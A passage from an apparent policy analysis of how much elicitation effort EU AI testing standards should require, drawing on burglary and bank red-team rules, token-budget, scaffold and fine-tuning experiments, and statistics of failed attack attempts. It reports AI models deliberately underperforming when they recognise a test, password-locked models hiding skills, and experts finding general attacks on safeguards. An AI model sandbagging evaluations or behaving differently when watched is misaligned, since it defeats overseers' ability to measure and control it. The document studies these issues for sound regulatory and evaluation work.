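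Capability tests fit this scoring method less well than safeguard tests because the tester is not breaking a defence. The second laboratory in the earlier example, for instance, fine-tunes a model and gets it to solve 27 of 40 hacking tasks. The five factors could still describe such work. If a laboratory reported that four skilled people got the model to solve 20 tasks in six weeks with a modest computing budget, an authority could judge what kind of misuser could do the same. But if the model never reaches 20, the laboratory has no attack to score and can report only the resources it used, so a minimum budget becomes necessary again.

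### Banks: at least twelve weeks

The rules for threat-led penetration testing of banks fix the process and the duration but not the attacks. The European Central Bank published the TIBER-EU framework for such tests in 2018, which national authorities could choose to adopt. Since January 2025, DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has required firms that the authorities select to carry out these tests, normally at least once every three years.

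Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190 sets out the details. A threat-intelligence provider first studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank then selects at least three attack scenarios, and a red team of hired or in-house attackers carries them out against the live systems without most staff knowing. The active attack must last at least twelve weeks. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years of relevant experience and at least two other testers with two years each.

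Twelve weeks is 60 business days, three times the 20 that the code of practice gives as an example for AI evaluations. The difference is larger than that, because the twelve weeks cover only the attack, while the code's 20 days cover the whole evaluation. The regulation does not guarantee a number of working hours, however, since a red team can spend part of the period waiting, for example for someone to open an email.

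If the red team gets stuck, the few people at the bank who know about the test can give it a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets it continue from the next stage. Without this help, the test would show nothing about the later stages, which a determined criminal might eventually have reached. AI testers can do something similar by using a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

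The test has no pass mark, but the bank has to fix the weaknesses found, and the authority confirms in writing that the test followed the rules. These duties come directly from EU law, without a harmonised standard or a presumption of conformity. The rules can leave the choice of attacks open because an authority follows each test and approves its main stages. A harmonised standard has to work without that supervision, so copying only the twelve weeks into one would lose much of what makes the bank test demanding.

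### What makes a fixed amount of effort workable

A fixed amount of testing effort makes sense only if the thing tested stays the same. A manufacturer can sell one design of door for years, which is partly why EN 1627 still recognises classes from 1999. An AI model is in one respect even better suited to repeated testing, because two laboratories can attack exact copies and start afresh each time. Testers damage a safe when they attack it, and Standards Malaysia lets them count only attacks on areas that earlier tests have not weakened. But providers change the filters, hidden instructions and connected tools around a model after release, and any of these changes can make a safeguard test out of date. A standard could reasonably fix the effort for a named version of the model and require a new test when the safeguards change.

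The tools must also be known in advance. A committee can describe a drill by its power and weight, and police can report which tools burglars use. Drafters could describe some of an AI tester's resources almost as exactly, such as a particular scaffold, five million tokens per attempt or a fine-tuning run on a stated number of examples. But they cannot list the methods a tester will think of when writing prompts, and a new idea may matter more than a tenfold increase in budget. Drafters also have no established record of real misuse from which to derive weights like the 25 units for a hammer drill.

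Burglary tests have an unusually clear result as well. One of the test blocks permitted for checking complete access to a safe is a cylinder 350 mm across and 400 mm long, which either goes through the hole or does not. Hacking tasks can be nearly as clear, because the model either obtains the hidden file or fails. But experts have to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, and two laboratories with the same budget could disagree about the same answer.

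Laboratories must be able to repeat the test, which is difficult even in older fields. BSI concedes in the introduction to EN 1143-1 that results depend on the testing team's skill. Standards Malaysia advises laboratories to seek accreditation, take part in cooperative tests and share experience. AI testing has no comparable network that regularly attacks the same model and compares results, although this would be cheap to arrange because models can be copied.

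The hardest condition to meet is that the laboratory should be better at attacking than the criminals. ESSA reports that laboratories usually open a product several times faster than burglars do, because they practise constantly, have the drawings and get several tries. A product that resists a laboratory for five minutes should therefore resist a burglar for much longer. With AI models, the attackers can have the advantage instead. A laboratory has a few weeks and a small team, while after release thousands of people can attack the model for as long as they like. A budget copied from the burglary standards would need a large safety margin, and those standards offer no guidance on its size because burglary testing has never required one.

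## Experiments on how results change with elicitation effort

A minimum testing effort would be easiest to justify if results stopped changing at a known level of effort. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found such a level for some kinds of test, but not for hacking tasks, where most models were still improving at the largest budgets the testers tried.

### Test-time computing

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the AI security firm Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks with unusually large budgets, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and that newer models gained more than older ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50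 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain required about twice as large an increase in budget as the one before.

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect in other fields. They counted a model as levelling off if, at the end of the tested range, its score was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

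| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain from the higher limit | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
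| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (a long simulated cyberattack) | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only twelve of its problems. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the higher limit was only about a third larger than the usual one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower baseline and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

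Some of the levelling off may come from the test's stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues' software ended a run once the model had given three equivalent answers in a row. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. A different scaffold might have pushed the model to try something new.

AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

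A low token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first. AISI estimated that the best models have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million. A standard that set the limit at 2.5 million tokens would understate the length of task these models can complete.

Other evidence suggests that results level off as elicitation effort increases. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher raised one agent's limit on software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger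 budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but hardly helped on a defensive benchmark in which models investigate past attacks.

When a single long run levels off, a tester can still make new attempts. The blogger joelbkr points out in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that many short independent attempts can match the gains of a longer run if a scaffold keeps the best answer. METR (2026) cites the extreme case of AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

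Retries help most when someone can check the answers. METR cites research in which the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold. Without an automatic check, however, common ways of picking the right answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. Retries therefore help a hacker, who knows when an attack has worked, more than an amateur who may not know which of a hundred different laboratory protocols to trust.

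A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. AISI paid about $10 on average, and always less than $60, for a run with the 50-million-token limit. At that average, the second laboratory in the earlier example would pay about $40,000 for a hundred tries at each of its 40 tasks. That is a modest expense for a leading AI company but a serious one for a small firm.

### Scaffolding and tools

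Scaffolding once improved results about as much as a new generation of models did. Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving an already trained model helped as much as increasing its training compute at least fivefold. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR's 2024 elicitation study as showing that elicitation affected results more than the model version did on certain agent tasks.

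AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses SWE-bench, an older set of software tasks, to compare, at each date, the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. Scaffolding made the most difference in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

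AISI also spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model for hacking tasks. The model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed. A minimum of, say, 5 million tokens per attempt would therefore require very different amounts of real effort from two providers with different scaffolds.

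Elaborate scaffolds do not always help. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the estimates from many random resamples of its results. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did better in only 14.5%.

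*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* found much larger differences on questions that require web browsing and file reading. The study ran five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting them as wrong answers halves it to 14. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only about 6 points. The basic scaffold had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain some of the difference.

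The GAIA study predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but among Anthropic's models the most capable one gained the most on the harder questions. Drafters therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve. A standard could set one scaffold as a minimum to make results comparable, but these experiments give no reliable way to predict how much a better scaffold would improve them.

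### Fine-tuning

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist training data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. The attacker could train an existing model further but could not build one this good from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods and the model's highest reasoning setting.

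In biology, fine-tuning made a large difference to some scores. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it scored below OpenAI's o3 model on all but one of the main biology tests.

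In cybersecurity, training the model on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither the trained model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other techniques, including a different kind of fine-tuning, added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to what limited the model in each field. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser. The original model never refused the hacking tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing its time badly, which more training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

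This suggests that a standard should require tests on a non-refusing version of the model before it requires very expensive training. The cheaper requirement would probably have revealed much of the biology result. But this was only one model, and it had already had extensive training of the same general kind. A model with less of that training might gain more from the expensive step.

Repeated attempts looked more promising than fine-tuning for the hacking tasks. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. They note that making that many attempts is feasible when someone searches public code for weaknesses, but would attract attention on a live system.

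The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. "High" is the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it put far more effort into testing than a company looking for an easy pass would have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data and better scaffolds might have elicited more capability.

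### Expert time against safeguards

AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart and recorded how long an expert took to find an attack that worked across many harmful biology requests. The expert needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

Under a standard requiring five hours of expert attack, the weaker system would have failed and the stronger one would have passed, although an expert could break both. A pass would still have been informative, since five hours is much longer than 10 minutes, but readers would need to understand it as "no break within five hours", not "secure". By December 2025 AISI had found an attack of this general kind in every system it had tested.

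Times from different tests are hard to compare. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to find a general attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The earlier seven-hour result came from a test of biology safeguards, where AISI says companies have put much more work into their defences, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened. OpenAI then updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

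Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no general break below an estimated $14,000.

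A result under an attack budget would look roughly like this, with a stated cost and no success. But the cost is small. The code of practice assumes that someone trying to steal a model's weights has up to €1 million, and a misuser with even a tenth of that could go well beyond what FAR.AI tested.

AISI also found almost no relation between a model's capability and how well its safeguards resist attack, so a provider could not skip the hours of attack testing because its new model is more capable than one that passed.

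### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a tester attacks a safeguard n times and fails every time. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts the bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

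| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a safeguard with a true rate of 0.5% passes | Chance that a safeguard with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 78% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 37% |

A safeguard that fails on average once in 200 attempts would pass the 300-attempt test 22% of the time. After release, at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed with 99% probability. This doesn't require a persistent attacker, because the attempts could come from 1,000 people trying once each.

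The test's rules matter as much as the number of attempts. If a provider could repeat a failed test and report only a pass, this safeguard would pass within five runs about 70% of the time. Dividing the attempts among different kinds of request also weakens the result. If 300 attempts are split equally among ten kinds, each gets only 30, and the bound for any one kind rises to about 9.5%.

All these figures assume that attempts are independent, as they are when a script sends the same prompt repeatedly. Real attackers read the reply and change their approach. For example, if an attacker's first attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the attacker has a 78% chance of at least one success within 50 attempts. If the chance stayed at 0.5%, reaching the same 78% would take 300 attempts.

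Experiments suggest that feedback can improve results substantially, though not on every benchmark. When McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 25 percentage points if the model learned whether each answer was correct and by 9 if it did not. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. The experiments tested models answering questions rather than people attacking safeguards, but an attacker gets much the same feedback by seeing whether the model complied.

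A skilled tester learns too, which makes the test more realistic but invalidates the calculation. If every attempt builds on the previous one, 300 attempts amount to a single campaign, so the sample size is one. If that campaign fails, the same formula shows that the success rate of such campaigns could still be as high as 95%. At least 29 separate campaigns would have to fail to show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. At seven hours each, that is about 200 hours of expert work, and the experts would have to avoid sharing ideas.

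A standard could require both kinds of test. Thousands of automated attempts would give a precise bound on how often known attacks succeed. Experts would look for new attacks in a few long campaigns, which would not produce a meaningful percentage.

### Whether testing has a natural stopping point

Evidence for a stopping point is strongest on tasks where extra effort gives the model little it can use. HealthBench is the clearest case, since every model's performance levelled off within 16,000 tokens. It is also the benchmark closest to the AI Act's high-risk uses, though it tests medical conversation and not a medical device. It might therefore be easier to fix the effort for an accuracy test in a standard for high-risk systems than for a hacking test in a standard for general-purpose models. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments tested a hiring tool or a similar product.

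McFadyen and colleagues' results give no such limit for hacking, and the right budget seems to depend on the model. Before late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of AISI's hacking tests. A committee that had measured the models of that period could reasonably have set a limit of a few million tokens, but that limit would have been wrong within months.

Researchers have suggested ways to set a separate stopping point for each model. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", under which testers would have to check that more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. METR warns that a score taken at the plateau is undefined if the performance curve never flattens. Such a rule would therefore also need a maximum budget, and a score still rising at that maximum would be only a lower bound on the model's capability.

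Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's joint tests with Irregular, this cost fell at first as the budget grew, then rose once the extra tokens went mostly to runs that were already hopeless. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to spend efficiently. It is less suitable for a safety test, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay well above that cost.

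Published research gives drafters limited help in deciding how much elicitation effort is enough, because many papers do not record how much was used. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

More attempts also do little to reveal the abilities of a model that deliberately performs badly in tests. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, its score levels off below its true ability, and a thousand failures are no more informative about that ability than ten. The statistical bound describes only how the model behaves under test.

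AISI confirmed that models can hide abilities in this way when instructed to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for models planning to underperform and found none, although a few models noticed the test and behaved differently. The search covered tests up to 2025 and relied on the models' written output, so it could have missed plans that did not appear there. AISI's detection methods were less accurate on a complex task with tools, partly because deliberate failure is hard to distinguish from a mistake.

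Fine-tuning is more useful here than repetition. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the skill back. The researchers knew which skill to look for because they had built the models. A tester facing a new model doesn't know this, and cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model has a skill that the test missed.

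## Ways to write an effort requirement, and the arguments for and against each

A standard could require testing effort in four main ways: by fixing an amount, describing an attacker whom the testers must match, setting a rule for when they may stop, or requiring the state of the art. More exact wording makes the presumption of conformity more valuable to a provider but goes out of date sooner.

### Four specimen clauses

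These sample requirements and their figures are invented for illustration. Each would apply to the earlier example, in which testers give a general-purpose model 40 practice hacking tasks.

> *Fixed amount (illustrative):* The provider shall make at least 100 attempts at each task, using the scaffold in Annex B and at least 5 million tokens per attempt. It shall repeat the test after fine-tuning the model on at least 200 worked examples.

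> *Defined attacker (illustrative):* The provider shall test with at least the skills, tools and money of the attacker in Annex C. For hacking, this attacker is a team of four experienced professionals with three months and €100,000 for computing.

> *Stopping rule (illustrative):* The provider shall keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds less than 2 percentage points to the share of tasks solved. It may stop at 100 million tokens per attempt, but shall then report that the score was still rising.

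> *Open duty (illustrative):* The provider shall bring out the model's capabilities with methods that reflect the state of the art. It shall record those methods and explain why they are adequate.

The fixed amount works like the burglary tests, and the open duty is close to the code of practice. The attacker clause goes further than the code because the standard describes the attacker, so the provider can't choose a weak one.

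### Who decides how much is enough

Somebody has to decide how much testing is enough, either before providers test or afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts. An open duty, such as a duty to drive carefully, gets much of its content only when a judge applies it. (Lawyers call this a "standard", but "open duty" avoids confusion with technical standards.) Rules usually cost more to create, while open duties cost more to interpret and apply.

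Suppose a committee would need to spend €2 million on experiments to justify a figure of 100 attempts, while under an open duty each provider would spend €100,000 per test to justify its own amount. The figure pays for itself after 20 tests, which takes six months if providers together run 40 tests a year. If new methods make the figure useless after ten tests, half of the money is wasted. A committee therefore has to consider how many tests providers will run before the figure goes out of date, as well as whether it is right today.

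Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. By this distinction, the stopping rule is a rule, but a more complicated one. The provider knows the formula before it starts testing but not how much work the formula will require.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares rules that prescribe a technology or method, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that make firms plan how to reach a public goal. Prescribing a method works best when firms are alike and their technology is stable. Prescribing a result works when the regulator can measure results cheaply. If neither condition holds, the case for making firms plan is strong.

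For AI testing, prescribing the result would mean requiring a test to find nearly everything a model can do. Nobody can check that, because nobody knows the model's full ability independently of the tests. Prescribing the method has a better chance of working for the most capable general-purpose models, since only a few companies build them, but the methods change quickly. Providers of high-risk systems also vary widely. The theory therefore favours planning duties, which is roughly what JTC 21 has drafted.

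Coglianese and Lazer also show how planning duties can fail. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow their plans. A testing standard like this would let a provider plan 100 attempts and make three. American meat processors, by contrast, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and keep records, and inspectors can check the records and take samples. Even with enforcement, Coglianese and Lazer see a difficulty, because what counts as good management is ambiguous.

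### The four clauses compared

| | Fixed amount | Defined attacker | Stopping rule | Open duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an auditor verify it? | Yes, from logs | Spending yes, skill only partly | Yes, if the logs cover every step | Only by judging the methods |
| Does the provider know when it has done enough? | Yes, before it starts | Roughly | Only once results level off | No |
| Can a provider meet it without real effort? | Yes, with repetitive attempts | Yes, with weak testers who look good on paper | Yes, with a poor scaffold | Yes, with a well-written justification |
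| Does it suit small and large providers? | Same cost for both | Same cost for both, and high | Cost depends on the model | Adjusts to size, perhaps too easily |
| Can the Commission assess it before citation? | Yes for clarity, less so for adequacy | With advice on real attackers | It can check the formula but not the eventual cost | Hardly, since it mostly repeats the Act |
| What makes it go out of date? | New models and methods, cheaper computing | Changes in who attacks | Kinds of effort that the rule ignores | Very little |

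### What an auditor can check

An auditor can get little practice in judging elicitation from providers' public reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reports with a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the reports examined gave full details of how the company had elicited the model. An auditor with access to internal records would see more, if the company had kept them.

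Official guidance is clearer about what to record than about how much testing to do. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide presents its practices as voluntary and acknowledges that consistent ones "are only beginning to emerge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

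The International Network wants testers to record every change they make during elicitation, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record the settings they discarded, the reasoning effort they used, and whether the model's safeguards were on. The Network's guidance sets no minimum for any kind of effort. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards and only partly covers tests of AI agents, so drafters could not copy it unchanged into a clause on hacking tests.

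The AI Security Institute has its researchers report failed elicitation experiments as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat them. An auditor would want the same records, because the final setup alone does not show how many approaches the testers tried.

Drafters could make a record-keeping clause as exact as they liked, and it would hardly go out of date. But it would not stop a provider from making only three attempts and recording them perfectly.

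### Counting attempts and matching attackers

A common objection to a fixed number is that it rewards quantity over skill. A script can send 100 slightly different versions of the same bad prompt in a few minutes. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and a count can't measure the more intuitive parts, which the institute treats as norms that its staff are still developing.

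Drafters could partly answer this by defining what counts as an attempt, for instance by requiring several distinct methods. They could also require a direct check of the testers' skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability behind a password, and the standard could require a laboratory to recover an ability hidden this way before it tests real models. A team that failed would not be ready, however many attempts it planned. Passing would be weaker evidence of readiness, because the team would know there was something to find.

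The attacker clause deals with skill more directly, and the industry already reasons this way. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, bases sufficient elicitation on what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives the example of someone who steals a model's weights but has little computing power or data for fine-tuning, and it advises against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. The Forum's members would pay for the testing, so they have an interest in assuming modest attackers. The advice is still sound, because a provider cannot match unlimited resources and could never finish testing under a clause that assumed them.

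An attacker clause also goes out of date more slowly than a required number of attempts. In three years, the team in the specimen will still have four people and €100,000, but it will have better tools, so the provider will have to use them too. The weakness is that it is harder for an auditor to check whether four employees are as good as four professional hackers than to check invoices and CVs.

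Following this clause literally would take four people three months, or about 240 staff days. METR designed its elicitation guidelines hoping that a small team, once set up and experienced, could follow them within a month, which is about 60 staff days for a team of three. Drafters could reduce the testers' work by letting them do part of the attacker's work and estimate the rest, as Common Criteria laboratories do, but the estimate would then need checking.

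A small provider may not have even three experienced testers and would probably have to hire a laboratory. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and which steps a tester with few resources should do first. For dangerous capabilities, there is a good argument against requiring any less effort from small providers, because a small company's model can do as much damage as an equally capable model from a large one. The argument is much weaker for a hiring tool whose likely attacker is an applicant with a doctored CV.

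### Stopping too early

A stopping rule requires more work for a model that is still improving than for one that is not. Running all the rounds also uses only about twice as many tokens as running the last one alone. If a tester starts at 1 million tokens and doubles the budget each round up to 64 million, the seven rounds use 127 million in total.

However, a poor scaffold can make results level off early, so the rule may allow the provider with the worst method to stop first. Drafters would need to combine the rule with a requirement for a minimum scaffold, and probably for fine-tuning, because a score that no longer rises with more tokens might still rise with more training.

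Drafters must also fix the size of each step. Otherwise, a provider could raise the budget by only 5% at a time and find that no single step added much.

Chance can also end the test. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the specimen's limit of 2 points means stopping after any doubling that yields no newly solved task. If the number of newly solved tasks per doubling follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, 37% of doublings yield none. The provider would then have a 75% chance of stopping within three doublings, although the model was still improving. Requiring two doublings in a row without a newly solved task would reduce that chance to 22%, and a larger task set would also help.

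### Publishing the test

Another objection is that providers may train their models for a published test. After the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling, researchers and providers should be able to read any cited standard. Knowing the tasks would help a provider train for the test, but knowing only that testers will make 100 attempts would not help much.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, the provider usually wants a low score, so the risk is that the model has been trained to do badly, rather than that it has memorised the answers. A provider could train its model to refuse or fail the 40 published hacking tasks without reducing its ability on similar tasks. In a safeguard test, a provider could train a filter to block the published attacks and little else.

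The usual solution is to keep the tasks secret and publish only the method. The International Network suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private. NIST (2026) has started a programme that tests volunteers' models in a closed environment, on data their developers have not seen. A European standard could similarly specify how to build the tasks, how hard they should be and how much effort to spend on them, and leave a trusted laboratory to write the tasks. The EU would still need such a laboratory, and different sets of secret tasks would have to be about equally hard, or providers would get different results by luck.

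Testers can also fit their own methods too closely to known tasks. The International Network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using about 70–80% of the tasks to improve prompts and settings and keeping 20–30% for the final test. This split causes problems when there are few tasks, since 40 tasks would leave only about ten for the final test.

Suppose the model can solve 60% of all tasks of this kind, and the company's threshold is 50%. The model would score below the threshold about 17% of the time with ten randomly chosen tasks, and about 7% of the time with 40. A standard that required separate final tasks would therefore need to set a minimum number of them.

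### When a minimum becomes a maximum

If a standard requires 100 attempts, a provider has little legal reason to make the 101st. It can already claim the presumption of conformity for its testing, and further attempts cost money and may reveal a problem it then has to deal with. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar effect in pollution control, where firms required to install a particular technology may come to rely on it and neglect other changes that would reduce their use of polluting chemicals.

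How much this matters depends on what providers already do. Suppose four providers make 3, 10, 50 and 400 attempts per task. If all of them moved to a minimum of 100, the average would fall from about 116 to 100. The first three would test more, but if the fourth had the most dangerous model, the standard might make things worse.

The fourth provider probably had reasons for making 400 attempts that would still apply under a standard. It may want to know what its model can do, and it knows that the AI Office can test the model harder. Some other companies' safety policies don't mention that elicitation should match attackers' efforts, so a minimum could greatly improve the weakest testing. On balance, the objection is a better argument against setting a low minimum than against having a minimum at all.

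A clause could also require providers to report the score after 10, 30 and 100 attempts, which would take little extra work. If the score was still rising steeply at 100, the AI Office would know that the provider had stopped at the legal minimum, before reaching the limit of the model's ability.

### Choosing the number

A standards committee could easily set the required amount of effort too high or too low. The AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. If specialists have that difficulty, a committee may well lack the expertise to fix one amount for every provider in Europe.

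An open duty still requires expertise, because it passes the decision to each provider and later to whoever checks the provider's work. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms generally know better than governments how to reach a public goal, but note that firms lack the motive to reveal what they know. Government institutes could run some of the experiments for a committee. This would be slower than asking the companies, but the results would be easier to trust.

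Any number would also be somewhat arbitrary, since nothing special happens at the hundredth attempt. For repeated automated attacks, drafters can derive a number from a goal, such as the 300 or so attempts needed to show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. The committee then has to argue about whether 1% is acceptable, a question that consumer groups and public authorities can also discuss. No such formula exists for staff days of expert attack, so a requirement of 60 days would rest on judgement, though that judgement could still be good enough to rule out one day of testing as too little.

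### Exactness against durability

The value of the presumption depends on how much easier it is to prove compliance with the standard than with the law itself. Under the fixed-amount specimen, a provider can prove compliance with its logs. Under the open duty, it must prove that its methods reflected the state of the art before it can claim the presumption. Article 55(1)(a) already requires almost the same thing, so the presumption helps the provider very little.

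Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make a similar criticism of robustness standards for high-risk systems. Vague standards leave each provider to interpret the requirement, which risks arbitrary choices. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards for shared principles and more specific ones for particular fields, with an updatable repository of methods. Bisconti and Galisai also want general standards to leave places for thresholds set by sector standards.

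Another problem with state-of-the-art duties is that providers may measure themselves against one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively. If every provider cut its testing by half, each could still cite the others' testing as the state of the art. The code of practice is meant to prevent this by defining the state of the art as going beyond best practice, but to apply that definition, an authority would need to know what better testing looked like.

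The explanation that the open-duty specimen requires might help. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate, and that development should stop if they cannot. It also finds that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Perhaps no provider could meet the duty today if authorities enforced it strictly, while lenient enforcement would mean accepting weak justifications and would add little beyond paperwork.

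More exact requirements tend to go out of date sooner, but this affects some parts of a test more than others. A token limit can go out of date within months. The number of attempts needed for a given statistical confidence doesn't change when a new model comes out, and neither does the need to keep logs or to test a version that doesn't refuse. Drafters would do best to be exact about these three things and to use a stopping rule for token budgets. They could describe the attacker in a short, separate part that they can revise without reopening the rest.

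### A minimum with a duty to go further

A clause can also set a fixed minimum amount of testing and require more when the result is close to a threshold. In the example, the company promises extra safeguards if the model can solve 20 of the 40 tasks.

> *Combined form (illustrative):* The provider shall make at least 100 attempts at each task on a version of the model that does not refuse. If the model solves 10 or more of the 40 tasks, the provider shall keep doubling the token budget until two successive doublings yield no newly solved tasks.

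The second sentence would also need a maximum budget. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice for benchmark comparisons. A model far below a threshold may not need an in-depth assessment after a modest improvement, but a model close to one does, because small benchmark gains may then mean real progress towards it. Developers may also decide in advance that a certain jump in performance, or a certain period of time, will trigger a deeper assessment, however far the model seems to be from the threshold. A standard could also adopt the time trigger, so that a low-scoring model still got a deep test every year, for example.

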